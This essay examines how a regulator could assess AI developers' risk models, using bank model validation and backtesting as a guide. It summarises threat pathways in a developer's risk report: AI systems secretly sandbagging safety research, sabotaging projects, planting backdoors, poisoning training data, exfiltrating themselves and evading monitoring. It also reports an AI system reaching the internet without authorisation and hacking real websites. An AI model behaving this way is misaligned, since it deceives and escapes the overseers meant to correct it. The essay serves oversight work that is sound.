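# How a Regulator Could Judge the Quality of an AI Developer's Risk Model

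## What an AI risk model is and what can be wrong with it

An AI risk model is a structured account, in numbers or words, of how an AI system could lead to harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. The companies that build the most capable AI systems use risk models to decide whether a new system is safe enough to run or release. Lawmakers in the European Union and California now expect these companies to assess such risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude systems, publishes its risk models and conclusions in documents titled "Risk Report".

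A regulator who receives a risk report has little basis for deciding how far to trust it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define the phrase and that experts do not agree on what it would mean. Their paper came out of a workshop with 22 specialists, and much of it is a list of unanswered questions.

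Engineers also use the word "model" for the trained neural network inside a chatbot, so Jackson and colleagues use the separate terms "risk model" and "AI system". An AI system is the trained network plus the tools, software and safeguards around it. They also warn against mistaking a test of an AI system for a risk model. Developers routinely run benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to see whether a system can, say, break into a computer. A high score shows that the system has a capability, but harm also requires someone who wants to attack, a target with a weakness, and defenders who fail to stop the attack. A risk model has to connect the capability to these other conditions.

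### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick gave the standard definition of risk in 1981. To state a risk is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, a likelihood *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

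Analysts often reduce the list to a single number, the expected harm, by multiplying each likelihood by its consequence and adding the results. This number is convenient but loses information. One certain death a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths have the same expected harm, but few governments would treat them alike.

### A risk model in numbers

The most detailed numerical proposal for AI comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method that multiplies how often somebody starts a harmful chain of events by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the harm when it does. In a companion paper, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks and built nine risk models.

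The first step is to choose scenarios. Nobody can model every possible attack, so the team combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept the nine combinations that seemed to matter most. One is a ransomware attack on a small company by an attacker at the third level of a five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists to the highest-priority operations of states.

In the second step, they break each scenario into parameters, which are the risk model's inputs: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage in dollars from each successful attack. They count attackers and attempts separately because AI could bring in new criminals or lead existing ones to attack more often, and the two call for different responses. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what hackers do, such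 as getting into a network and moving between machines inside it.

Third, the team estimates every parameter for attackers who make little or no use of AI. This baseline rests largely on historical data.

The choice of indicators comes fourth. Indicators are measurable signs of what an AI system can do. The cyber models use two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes in which companies pay people to find them.

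The fifth step uses human judgment to link the benchmarks to the parameters. The team asks cybersecurity experts questions such as "If an attacker had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty, what would be the chance of getting through this stage against this target?" Each expert gives a best guess and a range. The difference between these answers and the baseline is the uplift, or how much the AI system raises an attacker's chances compared with other tools. Because these sessions are slow and expensive, human experts worked through only one of the nine scenarios in full. For the others, the team used AI systems in place of the experts.

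Finally, a computer combines the parameters by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each parameter from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values and records the annual damage, then repeats this many thousands of times. The results show how probable each level of damage is, so an analyst can make statements such as "there is an X% chance that damage exceeds $Y in a year".

The team found that AI raised the risk across the nine models, but in different ways. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, attackers could do more in some scenarios, while in others they worked faster or less skilled people could take part.

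Murray and colleagues favor numbers mainly because others can show when they are wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses do not change, a reviewer can start by examining that prediction. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Murray and colleagues do not present their own figures as well tested, since there is little data on harm that anyone can trace to AI.

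### A risk model in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes risks mostly in words. Its 186 pages cover three dangers: misalignment, the automation of research, and biological and chemical weapons. Misalignment roughly means that something in an AI system's processing pushes it towards conduct that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to what the developer intended. The misalignment section is the most formal and covers two AI systems, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

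Its scenarios are eight pathways to catastrophe. An AI system could secretly hold back effort across safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant backdoors in code for later AI systems to use, or poison the data that will train them. It could copy itself out of the company and operate on its own, or run secretly inside the company. The last two pathways concern research at other AI developers and decisions in major governments. Anthropic had used the same eight pathways in its February 2026 report, under the heading of sabotage.

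The section then splits up the quantity it wants to bound, which is the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards have done their work. Two parts go to one side: harm by some route other than the eight, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. The rest, "covered risk", falls into three kinds. Known misalignment is the sort that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would show itself across a broad range of situations. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out the next move, which is to factor each kind into three terms:

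covered risk = Σ (probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated)

So far this is true by definition. The model's factual content is in eight claims, most of which assign a rough size to one of the terms.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
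| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when multiplied by harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Claims 7 and 8 cover the two parts that Anthropic set aside. Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1 is that the AI systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason and act harmfully without leaving traces that Anthropic's monitoring would pick up. The absence of worrying traces is good evidence that little is wrong if Claim 1 is true, but very weak evidence if it is false.

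Anthropic bases its overall risk rating on these claims. In April 2026, when it assessed a system called Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios noted. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. thezvi also noticed that "very low" was never available, because Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment alone is "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. Outside evaluators have also reviewed the section, including Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

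### A small invented example

Real risk models are too large to examine on a page, so this section uses an invented one. Suppose that 40 criminal groups pose as suppliers and try to get companies to pay invoices into the wrong bank account. Each group makes five attempts a year. An attempt has to get through three stages: an employee answers the message, the employee changes the supplier's bank details, and the payment goes out without anyone checking. The average loss from a successful fraud is $3 million. An AI system then becomes available that writes better messages and forges better documents.

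| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that the employee answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the employee changes the details | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the payment escapes a check | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Loss per successful fraud | $3m | $3m |
| Expected loss per year | $6m | $24m |

Without AI, there are 200 fraud attempts a year and one in a hundred succeeds, so two frauds cost a total of $6 million. With AI, there are 400 attempts and one in fifty succeeds. Because both parameters double, the expected loss quadruples to $24 million a year, an uplift of $18 million.

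### What can be wrong

A risk model like this can fail in seven ways: missing scenarios, the wrong structure, poor inputs, ignored dependence between inputs, calculation errors, an overconfident conclusion, and use for the wrong decision.

**Missing scenarios.** The fraud model covers only fake invoices. If the same AI system also lets criminals imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, the $24 million total doesn't include those losses. Omitting a scenario can only lower the total, because no scenario subtracts harm.

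Anthropic offers Claim 7 in answer to this worry, but thezvi does not accept it. In thezvi's view, explaining how each of eight listed dangers is under control gives little assurance about a ninth, unless the authors drew up the list without already thinking about how to handle the dangers on it. Anthropic's section also leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work by AI systems. thezvi objects that these had recently caused trouble, because most of the harm in the events at OpenAI that led to a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face looked incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process.

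**Wrong structure.** The fraud model multiplies constants, but if each attempt brings in twice as much on average, more groups will attempt fraud, and after a year of heavy losses, companies will start phoning their suppliers before changing any bank details. The first effect makes the $24 million estimate too low, and the second makes it too high. Changing the parameter values can't capture either effect, because the formula doesn't let one parameter depend on another.

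The SaferAI cyber models have a similar limit, since they hold defences constant while attackers improve. An analyst can represent more of the connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows link causes to effects with probabilities. But Jackson and colleagues explain that the arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so it still cannot represent feedback between attackers and defenders. They found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. They add that a model's structure is hard to change once work is under way, which is a reason for a reviewer to examine it early.

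A risk model can be wrong because its inputs are poor. Benchmarks show whether an AI system has a capability, but they don't reliably show how often people will use it or to what effect. They also become less informative as AI systems come to solve nearly every task, and some systems can tell when they are being tested. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records seldom note what part AI played. Experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no earlier data.

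A developer can even be wrong about its own safeguards. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic ran these exchanges over eleven months without the filters. An August report disclosed the lapse and downgraded the safety verdict that Anthropic had given itself in February. Any risk estimate that assumed the filters were on for all traffic used a wrong number. A developer's monitoring can also miss incidents. thezvi points to 141,006 instances in which an AI system under evaluation had internet access that Anthropic did not intend, three of which involved hacks of real websites. Anthropic found them only in a later review, prompted by the events at OpenAI. Such delays are a problem for a risk model that relies heavily on the developer noticing incidents.

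**Ignored dependence** is a fault that is easy to overlook because every input can be right. In the fraud model with AI, suppose nobody is sure how useful the AI system will be to criminals. Attempts per group could be 5 or 15, and the chance of escaping a check could be 0.1 or 0.3, with equal odds in each case. The averages are 10 and 0.2, as in the table. If the two parameters vary independently, four results are equally likely: $6 million, $18 million, $18 million again and $54 million, for an average of $24 million.

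But both parameters depend on the quality of the AI system. A good system raises both and a poor one raises neither, so the only possible losses are $6 million and $54 million. The average loss rises to $30 million, and the chance of losing more than $50 million goes from one in four to one in two.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Dropping it is laborious because someone would have to estimate the relationship between every pair of parameters. Five parameters make ten pairs, and ten parameters make forty-five.

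Verbal risk models have the same problem, but it is harder to see. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did, so its eight claims give much less protection than eight independent ones would. In Claim 6, Anthropic estimates how much harm it would prevent if an AI system had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. But in that situation, the company's tests would already have missed something large. thezvi concludes that mitigation would then be unlikely, while Anthropic calls it "somewhat likely". The third factor has to be estimated on the assumption that the first has come true, and detection works badly in that case.

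**Miscalculation.** Some errors are slips, such as entering a monthly figure as a yearly one, which would throw the fraud estimate off by a factor of twelve. Others look like reasonable choices. Suppose nine successful frauds in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $21 million. The average is $3 million, as in the table, but the typical fraud costs $1 million. An analyst who uses the typical loss would estimate $2 million a year without AI, when the correct figure is $6 million. Harm from AI probably also consists of many small incidents and a few enormous ones, so the difference between "typical" and "average" deserves a reviewer's attention.

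**An overconfident conclusion.** Even if every parameter in the fraud model without AI were exactly right, $6 million would only be the average annual loss. If frauds succeed independently at an average rate of two a year, about one year in seven will have none, and about one in nineteen will have five or more, with average losses of at least $15 million. Uncertainty about the parameters widens the range further. A report that gives only the $6 million figure leaves out most of what its author knows about how wrong that figure could be.

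Risk ratings expressed in words are vague. thezvi observes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so two readers can agree on the rating and disagree about the risk. A series of hedged claims is even harder to interpret. Anthropic argues that it would stop much of the harm from its own internal use of AI because a misaligned AI system would likely need several attempts, monitoring would likely cover many of them, the company would likely detect at least one, and it would then likely limit the damage. If "likely" means 80% each time, the probability that all four claims hold is 41%. If it means 95%, the probability is 81%. Both are ordinary uses of the word, and they lead to rather different opinions of the safeguard.

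### The same risk model for two decisions

The seventh fault is using a risk model for the wrong decision. A risk model can be good enough for one decision and useless for another.

Suppose a bank wants to know which of two safeguards to buy. Tighter checks on new accounts would cut attempts per group from 10 to 8 and reduce the expected loss with AI from $24 million to $19.2 million. A compulsory telephone call to the supplier would cut the chance of escaping a check from 0.2 to 0.05 and reduce the loss to $6 million, so the call is the better safeguard. If the analyst miscounted the criminals and there are really 400 groups, every loss figure is ten times larger, but the call is still better by the same ratio.

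The miscount did no harm to the ranking, but it invalidates the proof for a regulator who wants to know that expected losses stay below $50 million. Expected losses are below that limit with 40 groups but reach $240 million with 400.

A risk model can also pass the regulator's test but fail as a guide to safeguards. Suppose the analyst puts the chances at the second and third stages at 0.2 each, when the true chances are 0.1 and 0.4. The product is the same, so the total of $24 million is correct and the risk model passes. The analyst would expect holding the chance at either stage down to 0.1 to cut the loss to $12 million. In fact, doing so at the second stage would achieve nothing, and doing so at the third would cut the loss to $6 million.

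Murray and colleagues want risk models to show developers where an attack is easiest to block and which uncertainties deserve more testing. They also hope the models can support firm limits like those in aviation, where the US regulator allows a catastrophic failure condition less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Supporting such limits is far more demanding, because a developer needs a nearly complete list of scenarios and an honest upper estimate for each to prove that the total risk is below a limit. One well-supported scenario is enough to show that the total is above it, so missing scenarios weaken only a finding of safety. Anthropic's rating of "low" is a finding of safety, so a reviewer has to check that the list of scenarios is nearly complete and the upper estimates are honest.

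### Why outcomes rarely settle the matter

Validation means checking whether a risk model is sound and fit for the decision it supports. The most natural method is to compare the model's predictions with what later happens. This would work reasonably well for the invoice frauds, which somebody could count after a year or two. For catastrophes, it poses a dilemma because the test requires the outcomes that the risk model is meant to prevent.

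A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that a risk model is accurate. Suppose one model of an AI system puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year and another puts it at 1 in 50. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% under the first model and 90.4% under the second. Such a record would therefore only slightly favour the first model, even though the two estimates differ twentyfold.

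Frontier AI makes the test harder in other ways. If a high estimate leads a developer to add safeguards and no disaster follows, the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was correct or exaggerated. Developers also replace their AI systems within months, and one limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A clean record for one AI system is therefore weak evidence about the next.

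Smaller harms are better documented, but participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues expected them to be hard to estimate too. Sources differ widely on how much damage the same kinds of attack cause. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, it also becomes hard to find out how they would have done without it, and therefore how much of the damage to attribute to uplift from AI. Eventually, the only way to learn this may be to recruit people and run a trial.

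Murray and colleagues mention one catastrophic risk for which the historical record provides some evidence. The lack of attacks with biological weapons in recent years sets an upper limit on how frequent they can have been. That limit constrains the baseline, but it is much less informative about the uplift, since for most of those years nobody had an AI system that could have helped.

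## Independent model validation in banks

Banks have long checked numbers that their own staff would like to be low. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Regulators let many large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need, and a lower estimate of risk saves the bank money. Regulators therefore expect people who did not build a model to validate it.

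The classic American text on how to validate a bank's models is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced it with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, but the older text still describes the work better.

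### What a validator does

The bank in the invoice-fraud example wants to use its fraud model to choose between two safeguards. It first enters the model in an inventory of every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The entry records the model's purpose and inputs, who is responsible for it, when it was last validated and any restrictions on its use. If the finance department later wants to use the $24 million estimate to decide how much to set aside for losses, the inventory will show that nobody has validated the model for that purpose.

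The bank then rates the model's materiality. In the 2026 scheme, this depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the business its output affects. A model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement usually ranks above one that doesn't. The bank separately considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and number of assumptions. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than keep it on the list and watch for changes that would make it material.

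For a material model, the validator reviews conceptual soundness by examining the design and the evidence behind each choice, and by comparing the design with alternatives. For example, the validator checks where the figure of 40 criminal groups came from and whether the data describe this bank's customers or another bank's. The validator also tries extreme inputs to find out where the model stops making sense. With 1,000 attempts per group instead of 10, the fraud model predicts 800 successful frauds and a loss of $2.4 billion a year. This absurd result shows the validator that the model lacks feedback, without the need to wait for any frauds to occur.

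Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. The fraud model with AI predicts eight successful frauds a year. If that is right and frauds succeed independently, the count will fall between 3 and 14 in about 97 years out of 100, so the validator would look for a cause if there were 20 in a year. Backtesting is outcomes analysis on data from a period the developers did not use to build the model. When developers adjust a model, the agencies also wanted them to compare the old and new versions against real outcomes. If the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one.

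Models can also go wrong after approval, so validation includes ongoing monitoring. Validators check that the data are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without permission and that every component works as designed, which is called process verification. They also benchmark the model by comparing its estimates with others. The 2011 guidance warns that a close match should not make a bank too confident in its model. Validators also look at overrides, the cases in which staff used their own judgment instead of the model's output. If overrides keep improving the results, the model needs revision.

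The validator's findings go to the model's owner and to senior management, with a plan for correcting the faults. Until any significant faults are corrected, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints. If nobody can repair the model, the bank should reject it. In the fraud example, a validator might allow the bank to use the model to rank safeguards but not to set reserves.

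The older guidance also covers models that nobody can validate properly because there is too little data. The bank should record this limitation, tell everyone who relies on the results, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls.

### Effective challenge

Validation can become a paperwork exercise. The agencies' safeguard against this is effective challenge, meaning criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. In 2011 they wrote that effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence.

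Incentives come first because even a capable critic is likely to go easy on a model if they gain from its approval. Separating validators from developers helps, as does paying validators for the quality of their criticism. To be competent, a validator needs to know both the mathematics and the business in which the bank uses the model. Influence comes from formal authority, rank, and the support of senior managers.

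The agencies warned against relying on a model's users to criticize it. Traders have reason to complain when a model overstates risk, but not when it understates risk and so gives them a larger budget. Their criticism will therefore tend to push risk estimates down.

Influence is the easiest of the three to fake on an organisation chart. As better evidence, the agencies suggested a pattern of cases in which a bank changed a model, or stopped some uses of it, because of what the validators found.

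### What changed in 2026

| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns inputs into estimates, even if the inputs are expert judgments | A "complex" quantitative method; simple arithmetic and fixed rules are out |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing and influence |
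| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model |
| Failure to follow the guidance | No statement | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance sets no enforceable standards. The 2011 guidance was formally only guidance too, but banks and examiners came to treat it as more than that. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two by the law firm Orrick, mentions industry complaints that supervisors had applied the 2011 text more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. According to a footnote in the new guidance, the agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice.

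The agencies now write that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick calls this a notable shift, since the older text dealt at length with reporting lines and pay. But the agencies had already written in 2011 that independence is not an end in itself and should be judged by actions and outcomes. The new text drops most of the detail on what examiners should look for. This is reasonable if examiners can recognise a rigorous review when they read one, but those who can't have lost the signs that were easiest to check.

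A single footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies left them out because both technologies are new and changing quickly. The exclusion applies to banks' use of these systems, for example to assess borrowers. Other kinds of AI remain covered, and banks still have to decide for themselves how to control the excluded tools. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, announced that a request for information on banks' use of AI would follow.

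An AI regulator can still borrow the method. The footnote's exclusion applies to AI systems that do a bank's modelling, whereas a developer's risk model describes the harm that an AI system could do. SaferAI's nine cyber models, for instance, are ordinary simulations of a kind that bank validators know well. In eight of them, however, AI systems took the place of human experts, which brings those models closer to the exclusion.

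### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

An early test of the 2011 guidance came in 2012, when JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which were in effect bets on the creditworthiness of various companies. The office that invested the bank's spare deposits had made the trades. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee that investigated the loss, explained the models' role in a letter to regulators, the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013).

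The office measured its daily risk with value-at-risk, or VaR. A 95% VaR of $100 million means that, in ordinary markets, the portfolio should lose more than $100 million on only about one day in twenty. For four consecutive days in January 2012, the office's VaR exceeded both its own limit and the limit for the entire bank.

The office hurried through a new VaR model, which it expected to cut the figure by 44%, rather than sell anything to get back under the limit. Its head of trading had asked for the model the previous summer to get lower results. The bank's validators, the Model Review Group, approved it although they still had unanswered questions about how it worked. On its first day, it halved the office's VaR. The portfolio tripled in the first three months of the year, from $51 billion to $157 billion, and the new model registered no further breach.

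In May the bank concluded that the new model was understating risk and brought back the old one. Staff had made mistakes entering trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and repeated corrections to the formulas had caused more.

The office had some reason to distrust the old model. Losses should have exceeded the VaR figure on about five days in a hundred, but the analyst who built the replacement told investigators that they had not done so once in the previous year. This is decent evidence that the old model overstated the risk of the old portfolio, but it is no evidence that a different model would be right about a portfolio three times as large.

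When the OCC examined the bank afterwards, it found 40 VaR models in use that the validators had disapproved. Another model had run for several years without the required approval because its developers had not handed over documents the validators requested. The validators had not raised this with senior management. The OCC concluded that the validation group lacked stature and could not provide effective challenge "as required by regulatory guidance". That wording also shows that examiners then treated the guidance as binding. The OCC made the bank recalculate and raise its risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier assets more weight and is used to set capital requirements.

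The validators had therefore reached correct conclusions that nobody was required to act on. A second model also produced a correct result that nobody had to act on. At the end of February, the bank's main modelling team estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year under severe market stress, more than four times the estimate from seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The warning had come in time, before the largest trades in the second half of March.

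The model's estimate of $6.3 billion was close to the final loss and far better than the office's own figures, which put the most it could lose at between $200 million and $500 million. The Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs letter overstates the evidence when it treats this closeness as proof of the model's accuracy. The estimate was a worst case for markets under high stress, at 99% confidence, and the letter describes the conditions of 2012 as relatively benign. A loss of that size in calm markets suggests that the estimate may have been too low.

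The bank's supervisor, the OCC, also did not notice the switch at the time. The bank had not submitted the new model to the OCC because it did not plan to use it for regulatory purposes. Levin wanted regulators to shift the burden of proof to banks, which would have to show that an unconventional technique was at least as accurate as the one it replaced before using it.

### German loans and the European review

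JPMorgan is a single case, and it became famous because it went badly. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig looked at a whole banking system in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). From 2007, German banks could use their own models of default risk to calculate capital requirements, once supervisors had approved the models. Banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so the economists could compare loans under the new rules with loans still under the old ones.

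The banks' models predicted default rates that were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low, or 50 to 100 too few defaults per 10,000 loans. Loans made under the model-based rules also defaulted more often than the other loans, even though the models assigned them less risk. The financial crisis cannot easily explain the difference, because both groups went through it.

In the study, banks charged higher interest rates on the loans that their models rated as safer, which suggests that the lending staff's view of the risk was more accurate than the figures sent to the regulator. A validator who examined only the model's mathematics could have missed this. Comparing the official risk estimates with the interest rates would have been a better check.

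Supervisors can reply that they later looked for such faults and corrected many of them. The European Central Bank (ECB), which has supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, conducted its Targeted Review of Internal Models from 2016 to 2021. Inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings in 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. As a result, the banks' risk-weighted assets for the models under review rose by about €275 billion, or 12%. At the basic capital requirement of 8%, this comes to an extra €22 billion of capital.

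The increase partly reflects the ECB's restrictions on the use of some models until the banks had repaired them, so it does not measure error alone, let alone dishonesty. Still, the direction of the correction agrees with the German study. The review is good evidence that outsiders with access to a model and the power to restrict it can find and correct faults. It is less favorable evidence about the banks' own validators, who had worked beside these models for years. The process was also slow, and some of the loans in the German study were a decade old by the time the ECB's inspections were properly under way.

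### Which parts carry over to AI

Outcomes revealed all of these faults. Borrowers default every year, and traders tally their losses every evening, so supervisors can count the days on which losses exceed VaR. Supervisors can also run banks' models on identical test portfolios and compare the results. Nobody could repeat the German study for AI catastrophes, because there is no comparable record of outcomes.

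The other steps don't require data on catastrophes. An AI developer could keep an inventory that lists each risk model, the AI system it covers, the safeguards it assumes and its expiry date. The expiry date would matter more than it does in a bank, because developers replace their AI systems quickly.

Process verification would be useful straight away, because a reviewer doesn't need a theory of catastrophe to check that each safeguard listed in a risk report is running. It should catch lapses like the switched-off filters at Anthropic that The Next Web reported.

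Conceptual review can also find flaws when there has been no disaster. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic staff wrote the company's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, an AI system released in May 2025. For every pathway to catastrophe, they had to ask who would notice if the system misbehaved, whom that person would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. They found that two or three of the pathways depended on a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. They had also planned to base the case on three separate arguments: that the system was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would catch it if it tried. None of the three held up well enough alone, so they replaced them with a few dozen narrower claims.

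A regulator who borrows this method should probably use the 2011 definition of a model rather than the new one. The 2011 definition covered numerical estimates based on expert judgment, such as SaferAI's, and came with a footnote recommending rigorous control of purely verbal approaches as well. Orrick thinks the new definition may exclude approaches with qualitative inputs, in which case most AI risk models in use would not be subject to validation.

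The older guidance also helps in judging developers' common claim that their assumptions are cautious. The Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that picking an extreme value from a distribution is not conservative if the distribution is wrong. They expected a bank to define and measure its conservatism. If an AI developer assumes an unusually skilled attacker on each pathway it lists, that assumption adds no margin for pathways it left out.

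Outcomes analysis, the remaining part of validation, depends on data about actual outcomes. For bank models, a shortage of data is often temporary, and the agencies advised disclosing it and adding other controls in the meantime. For catastrophic risk from AI, the shortage may never end. A regulator who followed the same advice would let a developer use its risk model to compare safeguards or find weak points, but would not accept the model alone as proof that the total risk is low. The regulator would also ask for protection that works even if the estimate is wrong, such as tighter security or a narrower release.

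Speed is another difficulty. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. The pilot report took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. Anthropic published it in October 2025, more than five months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale. Bowman expects later reports to take less time because much of the groundwork is done.

### Who could challenge a developer's risk model from inside

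Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team resembles a bank's validators. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who did not help write the pilot report, wrote its internal review. According to Bowman, the team had access to all the same information as the report's writers. It checked the facts, analyzed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed that the risk was very low.

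There is little doubt about the team's expertise. Its head says in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that it also does research on "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. In one project, the team built systems with hidden harmful behaviour and found that ordinary safety training did not remove it. Such systems can serve as test cases for a risk model, and bank validators rarely have test cases as good. If the risk model's reasoning would lead to approval of a system that the team knows is dangerous, the reasoning is faulty.

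Independence is harder to judge. The reviewers work for the company whose product they review, but so do a bank's validators, and the agencies never considered that disqualifying. They asked whether the validators had a stake in the model's approval. An AI developer's staff may well have one if much of their wealth is in company shares. The review team will also be reviewing its own work whenever a risk report relies on its experiments. Because the field is small, the reviewers may also share the report's assumptions about which dangers are serious.

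There is some evidence that internal review has influence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that drafting the report and working with its reviewers substantially changed its account of the threats. It says this work also supported changes in how Anthropic trains its AI systems, meant to make their reasoning easier to monitor. But the report credits the whole process, which included an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so the internal team's share of the influence is unknown.

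The team's formal power is limited. Its head calls it a "second line of defense" whose opinions inform decisions by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety policy, but does not describe any power to veto those decisions. The pilot could not show what would happen after an unfavourable review, because both reviews accepted the risk rating. Anthropic (2025) also noted that the report was "not currently load-bearing" under its policy, because Claude Opus 4 had not reached the capability level that would have required one. JPMorgan's validators, by contrast, had rejected models at least 40 times, and the bank kept using them.

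Letting outsiders read the internal criticism would make it harder to suppress. Anthropic published the 2025 internal review, and METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of it. The team also reviewed a 2026 report on a later AI system, Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) again saw a draft. In another 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that it would ask internal and external reviewers to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate.

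A regulator could go further and ask for the record that the 2011 guidance treats as evidence of influence. For each risk model, a developer would list what its internal reviewers objected to, what it changed in response, and which objections it overruled and why. It would also list the releases it delayed or restricted because of a review. If that last list were still empty after several years, it could mean that the risk models were excellent or that the reviewers had no influence, and the overruled objections would help the regulator tell which.

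## Backtesting a model against outcomes

Banks can backtest their market-risk models because trading produces a new profit or loss every working day. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, sets the rules. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) turned the comparison of forecasts with outcomes into a test with fixed pass marks and financial penalties. The Committee also published the test's error rates, which indicate roughly how much data a regulator needs to judge a risk model by its outcomes.

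### The Basel test

The Basel test uses value-at-risk (VaR) at the 99% level, whereas JPMorgan's trading office used 95%. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on only one day in a hundred. If a bank's 99% VaR for tomorrow is $10 million and the portfolio loses $12 million, the day counts as an exception. A correct model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year.

The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, require a bank to measure each day's profit or loss in two ways. A VaR estimate covers the positions a bank holds at the end of a day, but traders keep buying and selling the next day. The bank therefore calculates its actual result and a hypothetical one that assumes nobody traded. The supervisor counts the exceptions on each basis and uses the higher count. Both results exclude fees, because steady fee income could hide trading losses.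 If the bank can't produce a figure for a day, that day also counts as an exception.

The count puts the model in a green, amber or red zone and determines a multiplier. A bank's capital requirement for market risk is essentially the model's estimate times this multiplier, so a bank whose model keeps understating losses has to hold more capital.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier after the reform |
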